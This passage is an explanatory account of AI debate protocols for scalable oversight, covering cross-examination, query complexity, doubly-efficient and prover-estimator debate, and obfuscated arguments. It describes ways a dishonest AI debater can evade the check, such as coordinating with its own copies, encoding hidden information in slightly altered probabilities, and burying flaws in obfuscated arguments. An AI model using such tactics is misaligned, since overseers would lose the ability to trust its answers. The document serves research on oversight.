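3. The verifier reads those entries and carries out that one step. If the result matches Alice's entry she wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

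If the right answer is "yes", Alice can write the true transcript, and every entry will pass. If it is "no", a transcript that ends in "yes" must differ from the true one somewhere. The first entry that differs cannot follow from the entries before it, because those are all correct. Bob finds this entry by running *M* once and comparing the two transcripts.

According to Theorem 5.3 in the paper, the debaters' time is of order *T* log *T*, as with halving, but the verifier's time falls from order *S* log *T* to order *l* log *T*, where *S* is the memory the program uses and *l* is the length of a question to the oracle. For a program with 2²⁰ steps and a million bits of memory, halving gives the verifier about 20 snapshots of a million bits each, or 20 million bits. If a question to a person is 10,000 bits long, the verifier in the new protocol handles roughly 200,000 bits, because finding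 each bit of the question takes a 20-bit address.

As with halving, at most one question reaches a person. Alice's computation determines its wording and Bob decides whether anyone will ask it. (Both protocols assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. Noisy answers need a different one.)

Bob has to choose the right entry as well as the right study. Suppose Alice misquotes a trial report so that a sound trial appears to have lost half its students. If Bob disputes the entry that says the trial is flawed, the judge reads the misquotation and agrees with Alice, so Bob loses. He should dispute the quotation itself, which the verifier can compare with the report without asking anyone.

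### Why the copies must not coordinate

The transcript works as a check because Alice has to commit to every entry before she learns which one Bob will dispute. Suppose the four batches of caffeine studies contain 4, 3, 2 and 2 qualifying studies, for a total of 11, but Alice claims 12. The correct running totals are 4, 7, 9 and 11. If she writes 4, 7, 9 and 12, the last step is wrong, because 9 + 2 is not 12. If she changes the third total to 10, the last step is right but the step before it is wrong, because 7 + 2 is not 10.

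Now suppose Alice keeps no record and answers only once she knows which step the verifier is checking. She gives the third total as 10 if the verifier checks the last step, and as 9 if the verifier checks the step before it. Every check passes, so the verifier accepts her false total of 12.

Separate copies of Alice can replace the written record. The verifier asks one copy for the third total and another for the fourth, and neither copy knows which step is in dispute. Settling on 10 beforehand doesn't help Alice, because Bob then points to the third step. She can cheat only if a copy's answer can depend on which step is in dispute. That happens if the copies can exchange messages, if Bob's objection is still in a copy's context, or if the wording of a question reveals its purpose.

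In the same way, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE. In the halving protocol, the verifier must be able to read every snapshot Alice states. If the snapshots are too long, she can only describe them loosely, and an enormous number of snapshots may fit her description. She can then pick whichever one suits the half that Bob disputes, as she did with the iceberg. With cross-examination, Bob asks copies of Alice from the start of the debate for single bits of a snapshot. Their usual answers amount to one fixed record, so he can search it for the error as though she had written it all down. Barnes and colleagues found that this raises the power of debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, even when the solutions are exponentially long. Complexity theorists already knew of the same jump in interactive proofs, where a verifier can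 decide PSPACE with one untrusted prover and NEXP by questioning several separately.

A dishonest Alice therefore has an incentive to coordinate with her own copies while remaining unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates lose unless they make the same move and nobody can plan in secret. If teammates settle on a move, their opponents can predict and beat it, but if they choose at random, they often fail to match. The group thought that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to keep, and that training on it might be unstable.

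### Counting the bits the verifier reads

Alice's transcript can be very long, but the verifier reads little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how little for a function *f* that takes *n* bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob that it is 1, and they take turns writing bits. The verifier then reads some bits of the input and of the debate, one at a time, and decides. The **debate query complexity** of *f*, or DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits a verifier can read and still always decide correctly, provided the honest side plays well. Bits of the debate that the verifier doesn't read aren't counted.

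Their main tool is a bound for circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If a circuit computes *f*, then

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

The proof uses cross-examination again. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if Alice has written 1 there. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits, and then three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. Everybody knows the circuit's wiring, so the verifier can tell where the inputs are and what the gate should output.

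If *f* is 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If *f* is 1, she must either write 1 at the final gate, which concedes the debate, or write a wrong output for some gate.

For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, Bob's pointer takes 20 bits and the check takes 3, for a total of 23. A circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, needs 43 bits. The method saves nothing on very small circuits. Checking that a study meets all four criteria takes three AND gates, so the verifier would read five bits, two for the pointer and three for the check, instead of the four bits that record the criteria.

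Debaters can also walk down the circuit from the final gate, much as they walked down the tree of caffeine studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the walk takes at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on its longest path. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the walk may take 1,001 bits, while writing everything out and pointing takes 23.

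The bound leads to the main theorem, which states that the functions with a DQC of order log *n* are exactly those that efficient debate can decide. Formally, this class is PSPACE/poly, or PSPACE with a modest amount of fixed advice for each input length. The proof of one direction starts with an ordinary debate whose verifier runs in polynomial time. Alice adds a transcript of the verifier's computation, and Bob points to one gate in it. The verifier then only has to check that gate. The number of gates is polynomial in *n*, so its logarithm is of order log *n*.

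In the other direction, a verifier that reads only *a* log₂ *n* bits can reach at most *n*ᵃ different positions across all the values those bits could take. The debaters can leave out every round it would never read, so the debate has polynomial length. A polynomial-size table of what the verifier does in every case then serves as the advice.

If *f* depends on all *n* bits of its input, the verifier in any protocol needs at least log₂ *n* queries to be able to reach every bit. Letting it choose positions at random saves at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum for a function that depends on the whole input, and the theorem guarantees only that some constant multiple of it is enough. If the original verifier's circuit has *n*² gates, for example, their bound is 43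 queries.

### Limits of the bit count

The model assumes all-powerful debaters. This hardly matters for a circuit of a million gates, which any computer can evaluate. But the theorem also covers problems such as counting the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, where a verifier might read only a few dozen bits of the debate but no honest Alice could produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when debaters have limited computing power. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate works for limited debaters, but only on a narrower class of problems. A further difficulty is that debaters may be too weak to find a mistake at all.

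Checking one disputed entry also does little to control what the other entries convey. Holland and colleagues studied a version of cross-examination in which Alice reports a probability at every step and the verifier tolerates small errors. She can change each figure slightly, say from 0.75 to 0.76, in a pattern that carries information unrelated to the task. One figure reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without making her lose the debate. Holland and colleagues propose having Bob test for a persistent bias over a run of rounds, which gives the verifier more work.

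The bit count does not handle human judgements well. In the 23-bit example, the verifier uses 20 of the bits only to find the disputed gate, which a computer can do without human help. It then settles the dispute by checking the last three against the fixed rule of an AND gate. A gate could instead be a person's opinion of a 5,000-word trial report, which takes up about 240,000 bits as plain text. If Bob disputes that gate, the count rises from 23 to roughly 240,000, although one person still answers one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of such human judgements on the total as an open problem.

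## Doubly-efficient debate and its count of human judgements

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the questions people have to answer, not the bits a verifier reads. They also limit the computing power an honest debater needs, which the 2018 proposal did not.

In slides for a talk on the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add two aims: to allow for noisy human judgement, and to make lying harder than refuting a lie, even when the liar can compute far more than its opponent.

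### What the honest side can afford

A debate protocol has three costs: the debaters' running time, the verifier's running time, and the number of questions the verifier asks people. A debate is **doubly efficient** if it meets three conditions:

- The honest debater's running time is polynomial in the length of the problem.
- The verifier's running time grows no faster than the length of the problem and the length of a question to a person.
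- The number of questions to people grows more slowly than the problem, and ideally does not grow at all.

"Doubly" refers to the honest debater and the verifier. The dishonest debater may use any amount of computation, and the honest one must still win more often than not.

Without the first condition, a protocol could be sound in theory but useless in practice, because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, an honest language model might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution. Under their protocols, an honest debater does little more work than it would need just to solve the problem.

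The protocols need two debaters because they treat human judgement as a black box. The methods that let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover use the exact definition of whatever the verifier is checking, and nobody has such a definition of "a clear methodological flaw". Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about single provers are false once a computation can consult a black box. A second debater solves this problem because Bob can also predict what people would say, and he gains by exposing Alice's errors.

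### People answer in training, and nobody does in use

Alice and Bob may need thousands of human opinions to carry out a long plan, but they predict these themselves. Training on a debate therefore requires humans to answer only the questions the verifier asks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume only that the debaters can predict human answers accurately. The debaters may still lie about their predictions, so the verifier has to ask real people instead of a third model.

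After training, the debate still runs, but no person takes part. The user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If he does, nobody polls raters to find out who is right, and the user has no answer to rely on.

Once the system is in use, the guarantee therefore depends on how well training went. The theorems show that an honest strategy exists, that a model with limited computing power can carry it out, and that it wins more often than not, but they don't show that training will find it. If Bob has learned to overlook a certain kind of error, that error will pass because no rater is there to notice it.

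### A protocol for raters who disagree

When raters disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat an answer as coming from a randomly chosen person. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback already treat choices between two responses this way.

Random answers give Alice a new way to cheat. Suppose raters would split evenly on ten of the caffeine studies. An honest run would keep about five of them, at random. If Alice could choose the answers herself, she would keep the studies that favour her conclusion and drop the others. Bob could not fault any single entry, because half the raters would have given that answer. But an honest run would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing her exact selection.

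In the protocol for noisy judgement, Alice therefore states a probability, and chance picks the answer. The transcript consists of single bits, and each one goes through the same steps:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, meaning "yes", given the entries it depends on. If the bit comes from ordinary computation, this is 0 or 1. If it is a person's answer, it is the share of raters who would say yes.
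2. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. Neither copy knows the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it.

If Bob stops the debate, the verifier checks only the current step. If that step is a human judgement, the verifier polls a large sample of raters and rules for Alice only if the share who say yes is close enough to the figure she gave. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier takes the last bit as the result without polling anyone.

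The draw is fair if at least one copy is honest. If Bob's copy picks its number uniformly at random, adding any fixed number and dropping the whole part still leaves every result equally likely. This fails if Alice's copy sees Bob's number before choosing its own, because it could then pick a number that gives the result Alice wants.

In the caffeine review, Alice states a share of 3/4 for the study she considers flawed. Suppose the copies answer 0.62 and 0.85. These add up to 1.47, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.47. This is below 0.75, so the entry records a flaw and the study is excluded. If the copies had answered 0.06 and 0.85, the result would have been 0.91, and the study would have been kept.

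Bob gains nothing by stopping the debate because he dislikes the draw. The verifier polls raters, and if three quarters of them see the flaw, as Alice said, he loses. He should stop the debate if her figure is too high or too low. If 95% of raters would see the flaw, Alice loses even though most of them agree with her that the study should be excluded. This is because her figure gave the study a one in four chance of staying in, when it should have had one in twenty.

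### How far small errors can carry

Neither Alice nor a poll can determine a share exactly, so the verifier has to accept small errors. A dishonest Alice can then misstate every figure by slightly less than the verifier would notice. Whether this matters depends on how sensitive the plan is to such changes.

Let *M* be the plan, *O* the raters' actual answers, and *O*′ any other way of answering the same questions. The plan is **K-Lipschitz** if, for every *O*′ and every input, the following holds:

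|P[*M* returns yes with *O*] − P[*M* returns yes with *O*′]| < *K* × (the largest gap between *O* and *O*′ on any one question)

The gap on a question is the difference between the two probabilities of a "yes". If *K* is 2 and no share is off by more than 0.01, the chance that the whole plan returns "yes" is off by less than 0.02.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with two statistics about a population: the mean of everybody's yes-or-no answers, and their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people say yes. If 1,000 people who would all say no each had a one in 1,000 chance of saying yes instead, the expected mean would rise by only 0.001, but the chance that the XOR is 1 would rise from zero to 43%. The researchers consider it almost meaningless to ask for a statistic that a single mistaken answer can reverse.

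The paper's example of a legal contract is closer to the XOR than to the mean. Since every passage has to be right, the obvious plan is to ask one rater about each and reject the contract if anyone objects. For a contract of 1,000 passages, this plan always accepts if every rater would approve every passage, but accepts only 37% of the time if one rater in 1,000 would object to each passage. A change of 0.001 in the rate of objection to each passage therefore changes the probability of acceptance by 0.63, so *K* must be above 630. For a plan of this kind, *K* grows with the length of the contract.

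A better plan would be to ask 101 raters about each passage and take the majority answer. Stray objections then hardly ever matter, and the same calculation for this contract gives a *K* below 3. The extra raters take up no human time because Alice and Bob only predict their answers, but the transcript becomes about a hundred times longer. This works less well if raters are almost evenly split on some passages. UK AISI likewise leaves this to the plan, which has to include enough people to overcome noise.

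Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no value of *K* for the caffeine plan, but one can find rough limits. If the plan asks one rater about each of 40 studies, *K* can't be much above 40, because an error of 0.01 in each share changes one or more of the 40 answers in at most 40% of runs. If different answers from people could turn a clear yes (a probability above 2/3) into a clear no (below 1/3), *K* must be greater than 1/3. *K* would be near the bottom of this range if most studies could be included or left out without changing the conclusion.

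### Theorem 6.2

Suppose a plan of *T* steps returns "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. Suppose also that the plan is K-Lipschitz and that a question to a person is *l* bits long. Theorem 6.2 states that there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which:

- an honest debater's running time is of order *K*²*T* log *T*
- the verifier's running time is of order *K*² + *l* log *T*
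- the verifier asks people a number of questions of order *K*²
- the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 if Alice is honest, and a false one with probability at most 2/5 if Bob is honest.

The number of human answers depends on *K*, not on *T*. If *K* stays the same, a plan with a billion steps needs no more answers than a plan with a thousand. When judgements never vary, by Theorem 5.3 a single human answer is enough, so the *K*² comes from variation in the judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

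"Order *K*²" hides a constant, and the constant is large. The protocol sets *d* = 150*K*, rounded up, and derives everything else from *d*:

| Quantity | Formula | Value when *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error that an honest Alice almost never exceeds | 1/(8*d*) | 1/1,200 |
| Gap at which the verifier rules against Alice | 1/(4*d*) | 1/600 |
| Gap at which an honest Bob stops the debate | 1/(2*d*) | 1/300 |
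| Human answers after an objection | 192 × *d*² × log 100 | 19.9 million |
| Predicted answers per step, for each debater, in a plan of a million steps | 192 × *d*² × log(100*T*) | 80 million |

(The logarithm is the natural one, because the proof uses it to cancel a power of *e*.)

Bob needs a larger gap to object than the verifier needs to uphold the objection, because both work from samples. If Bob measures a gap of 1/300 and his estimate is off by at most 1/1,200, the true gap is at least 1/400. If the verifier's poll is also off by at most 1/1,200, it will still show a gap of at least 1/600. An honest Bob therefore almost never objects to something the verifier then lets stand.

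The sample is so large because the poll has to measure a share to within 1/1,200. With 20 million answers, the proof shows that the chance of a larger error is at most one in 50. At five minutes each, those answers would take about 830 years of full-time work and settle one objection about one study. Carrying out the plan, with one rater for each of the 40 studies, would take 40 answers. For the 1,000-passage contract with one rater per passage, where *K* is above 630, the formula gives nearly 8 trillion answers, compared with 1,000 for asking about every passage.

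Two simple changes greatly reduce these numbers, so the proof was plainly not meant to make them small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same assurance with a sixth as many answers, or 3.3 million. The factor of 150 is also larger than necessary, since it limits the effect of undetected errors on the final result to 1/150, while the distance between 2/3 and an even chance is 1/6. With *d* = 20*K* and Hoeffding's inequality, the same proof still requires about 59,000 human answers for one trial when *K* is 1, and the thresholds become 0.59 and 0.44 instead of 3/5 and 2/5.

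Large lies take far fewer judgements to expose. If Alice states that 3/4 of raters see the flaw and only one in ten does, a sample of 30 would almost always show it. The millions of judgements are needed to catch small errors, which the verifier can't ignore because Alice might make one at every step. If the raters are a fixed pool of 500 experts whose opinions don't change from day to day, the verifier can instead ask all 500 and know the share exactly.

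The tight tolerance can also make honest debaters lose. If Alice states 0.75 and the true share is 0.76, Bob can object and win, even though her prediction would ordinarily count as excellent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and leave open whether an approximately correct prediction would suffice. The share also depends on who the raters are. Specialists in trial design and members of the public may see quite different numbers of flaws, so Alice has to know which group the verifier will ask.

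No poll of any size corrects a mistake that most raters share, since it only measures more precisely how many of them make it.

### The computer-checked proof

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. He called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

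In the formal version, an outside source of randomness replaces the numbers that come from the two copies in the printed version, and Bob decides whether to object before the draw instead of after it. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the Lipschitz condition has to hold only for the input in dispute, not for every input, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. This helps with the contract that has 101 raters per passage, because its *K* is low even if another contract, with passages that divide the raters, would have a high one.

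The constants differ too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise anyone who is unsure to trust the formal ones. The Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only oracle queries, so the claims about total running time still depend on the printed proof. It also assumes that raters' answers are independent random draws, which no proof can establish about real people.

### When Alice also writes the plan

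So far the researcher has written the plan. Often the person asking has only a question, such as whether caffeine improves learning, and wants the AI system to work out how to answer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case with a **witness**, which is complexity theorists' word for a proposed solution that somebody can check. Alice supplies a plan and a step-by-step justification of it. The debate then concerns a fixed set of instructions:

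1. Go through every step of Alice's plan and its justification, and check that each is clearly correct.
2. Carry out the plan.

People judge whether a step is clearly correct, just as they judged the alleged flaw in a study. Suppose Alice's plan uses final exam results to measure learning, and she states that 90% of raters would find her justification for this clearly correct. If Bob thinks far fewer would, he stops the debate there and the verifier polls raters on that one step. Bob cannot raise this objection when the researcher writes the plan, because both debaters must then take the plan as given.

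Theorem 7.2, which covers this version, has the same resource bounds and thresholds as Theorem 6.2, but they apply to debaters who already have the witness. They exclude the time Alice spends finding a good plan, which may be most of the work for a hard problem.

Alice's freedom to choose the plan also limits what her victory shows. In the formal definition, the answer is "yes" if at least one witness passes the check and leads to "yes". Suppose raters would approve a plan based on exam results as readily as one based on memory tests, but only the memory tests show a benefit from caffeine. Alice can submit the memory-test plan and win honestly, while a debater arguing that caffeine does not help could win another debate with the exam plan. To prevent this, the instructions would need a further check, for example that no equally good plan leads to the opposite answer, and raters would find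 that much harder to judge than a single step.

### What people must be able to check in principle

All of these theorems concern work that people could check without debate if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a key requirement and limitation. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning, and people must be able to tell whether it is right by carefully analysing the whole record, however long that takes. With debate, the human judge checks one step instead of analysing the whole record.

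The caffeine review meets this requirement because a patient team could read all 40 studies, judge each one against the criteria and redo the statistics. A contract meets it if lawyers could go through every passage and agree on what would make it acceptable. In both cases, people could do the checking themselves without a debate, but it would take a great deal of work.

An AI system might instead reach a correct answer quickly but be unable to explain it in steps a person could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect very powerful systems may do this, and ask whether another protocol could keep the honest debater's work manageable in such cases. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to the problem of guaranteeing correct judgements on as wide a class of tasks as possible.

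## False arguments whose faulty piece cannot be found

In the caffeine review, the researcher's plan fixes every step, so Bob can find a bad entry by carrying out the plan himself. He loses this advantage when Alice decides how to break a question down. He may know that her conclusion is false without knowing which piece of her argument is wrong. A person could settle the debate by checking the faulty piece, but nobody knows which one it is.

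Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after encountering it in their debates between people. In an **obfuscated argument**, only a few of very many steps are wrong, and neither debater can feasibly find them. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning her copies can't reveal it.

### The factors of a 617-digit number

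The post's own illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and no known method could find the factors of this one in a reasonable time. Bob says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, and Alice says that it has none. She chooses a number *X* and divides her claim into two:

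1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

(One of the two primes lies below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other above it, so in this simple form Bob would always know one claim that is false. The difficulty appears in full if both claims cover only numbers up to the square root.)

Bob knows that one of Alice's two claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could factor RSA-2048, since each choice would halve the range and about a thousand choices would leave only the factor. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end at a true leaf, such as "this particular number does not divide RSA-2048", so Alice wins.

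Bob can offer his own argument, a proof that his test for primes is reliable. It also makes two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never wrongly reports a factor. Alice can reply, as Bob did to her argument, that one of these claims must be wrong, although she doesn't know which. A judge who checks one step of Bob's proof will find it correct, but the same is almost always true of a step in Alice's argument.

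Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find an error supports his argument but not his opponent's. They expected arguments in ordinary language to be harder to tell apart, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

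### A recipe for obfuscation

Alice can defend a false claim *F* without relying on a famous hard problem. She picks a statement *A* that has about an even chance of being true, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is true, the implication is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, her first claim is false but the implication holds, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. As long as nobody knows whether *A* is true, nobody knows which of her two claims is wrong.

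She can then split each half in the same way. To defend *A* she picks another uncertain statement *B*, and claims that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A* then *A* is true. She defends the implication with a third statement, *C*. Of the four resulting claims, exactly one is false:

| If the facts are | The false claim is |
|---|---|
| *A* true, *C* true | *C* implies that *A* implies *F* |
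| *A* true, *C* false | If *C* implies that *A* implies *F*, then *A* implies *F* |
| *A* false, *B* true | *B* implies *A* |
| *A* false, *B* false | If *B* implies *A*, then *A* |

If the three statements are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, every claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten levels of splitting, still only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

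The recipe is less precise for debates in ordinary language. Alice looks for a subclaim that an honest debater might make, and that is probably true if her answer is right but only about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected so many false assumptions that they easily support her answer.

### What the physics debates showed

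Barnes and Christiano published trees of this kind for three of their physics questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such a tree for every physics question they were studying.

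Barnes and Christiano also wrote out honest trees for comparison, and these didn't look very different from the dishonest ones. Two already had about 30 nodes when less than half written, and an error in any one of many nodes could have undermined the conclusion. At the leaves, the two sides never disagreed by more than about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

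An expert may find Alice's argument suspicious without being able to explain why. One reader of the post suggested that Bob should start a new debate about whether her argument is obfuscated. The reply was that Bob's reason may be only a feeling, gained from working on many physics problems, that one approach is clean and another messy. Debate works badly for this kind of knowledge, which comes from noticing patterns rather than reasoning step by step.

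The evidence consists of worked examples, with no success rates or comparison group. The same reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published trees, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The examples do show that skilled people could build such arguments about ordinary physics, where no cryptography hides the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. An argument meets this condition if it is small, or if it would stay correct unless many of its pieces were wrong. In complexity theory terms, debaters with limited computing power can settle only problems in MA, a class in which a prover writes out a whole proof and a fast checker, which may use random numbers, verifies it. The 2018 theorem covered PSPACE, a far larger class.

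Doubly-efficient debate stays within the limit on size, since Alice must write the full transcript and Bob must be able to redo it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, for an AI system that writes software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Later protocols instead rely on arguments that can hold despite some errors.

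### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who says how likely each piece of her argument is to be true. A person still answers only one narrow query, at the end, but Alice chooses which one. In the corrected version of July 2026, the debate goes like this:

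1. Alice answers the main question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the parts. This also fixes a probability for each part.
4. The verifier draws one combination at random from Bob's figures, applies the aggregator, and compares the result with Bob's probability for the claim. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she stated, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
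5. Alice picks one of the parts. It becomes the new claim, with the probability Bob gave it, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At a leaf, a person says whether the claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to whether Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she stated.

Suppose Alice has split a false claim into 100 parts that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one part is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each part is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each part a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent because every combination the verifier can draw contains one false part.

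Alice picks a part and says that Bob's 99% is too low. If the part is true, which happens 99 times in 100, she gains 0.01. If it is false, she loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying "too high". She could gain 0.99 by picking the false part and saying that 99% is too high, but she would have to know where the flaw is.

Bob is like a programmer who reviews a colleague's code and finds all the logic crammed into one enormous function. The programmer may not be able to find a bug, but he can say that there probably is one.

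One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two have access to the same knowledge, for example because they are the same model. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Even between equals, Bob's task could be very hard to learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot tell from the truth, on average over the questions. This Bob needs only moderately more computation than she does. The proof constructs him by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could exploit an error. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, so the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The bound on his size also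 contains a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of parts in each split, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

### Why true arguments must be stable

Bob can use the same figures to defeat an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 parts are true, but Bob says that the claim is false and that exactly one part is false, so he again gives each part a 99% chance of being true. Alice, who knows that every part is true, picks one and says that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01 because Bob is nearly right about each part, even though he is completely wrong about the claim.

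The **stability** condition excludes such cases. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. For 100 parts that must all be true, *ρ* is 100, because a 0.01 probability of error in each part can make the claim's answer certainly wrong.

If *ρ* is 4 and Bob is off by 0.8 about the claim, he must be off by at least 0.2 about one of its parts, or Alice can expose an inconsistency. He can reduce his error to 0.05 in the next round and to 0.0125 in the one after. But the protocol multiplies the stakes by *ρ* each round, so an error a quarter of the size carries the same penalty. Alice can claim that penalty whenever Bob finally tells the truth or a person does it for him.

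For a debate with *d* levels of splitting, the theorem gives an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any Bob, provided she can answer every part she creates and her splits are stable. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, this bound is 1/256. An Alice who always lies has an expected payoff close to zero against a suitably chosen Bob. Training has to detect a difference of about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), so the number of debates needed grows in proportion to *ρ*^*d*.

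An earlier preprint defined stability using the probability of each part given the answers to earlier parts, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and replaced these conditional probabilities with each part's overall probability. The June 2025 post describes the older version, in which Bob's estimates can depend on whether earlier parts are true.

Soundness holds even for unstable splits because Bob can still keep a lying Alice's payoff low on average, but an honest Alice may lose. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe. Alice needs only one stable way of arguing for a true answer, and they show that one exists if enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. However, people may struggle to tell whether evidence is independent. For example, ten caffeine studies may look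 independent even though they all use the same students' exam results.

### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her 2020 post, she had asked how to distinguish long, fragile arguments that are true from false ones that look the same. A protocol can always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and she pointed out that Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol does not solve the examples in her post. It excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. She also thought the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, was a bit misleading.

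Irving agreed. He said that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped for more human studies and for datasets designed to elicit obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested that the result should be significant news to most people who knew of the problem, because it limits the harm to completeness. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem.

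None of them disputes the theorem. Its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would know which part of an argument was false, if any were. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so such a protocol could accept a long proof that *ρ*-stability excludes.

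Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters have a textbook's proof of one theorem, which the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses another theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau was unsure what could serve as independent evidence in that argument.

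### Bob draws lots

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It sets a limit *ρ* on how sensitive Alice's argument may be to errors, and each round has the same steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into parts and answers each one. The aggregator must turn these answers into her answer to the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the figure is above *ρ*, she loses.
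3. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part.

After *d* rounds, a person answers the leaf that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her and loses otherwise.

Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that depends on whether most published papers in a field support it. If Alice says two thirds of them do, her conclusion can be false only if she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counted as support. If Bob checks one of the papers she counted at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If she says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

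**Fractional block sensitivity** extends this reasoning to any aggregator. Take Alice's answers to the *q* parts of a claim. A set of parts *B* is sensitive if reversing her answers to exactly those parts would reverse the result. Bob gives each part *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight with which he can do this:

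minimise *t*₁ + … + *t*_*q*, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ over *i* in *B* ≥ 1 for every sensitive set *B*.

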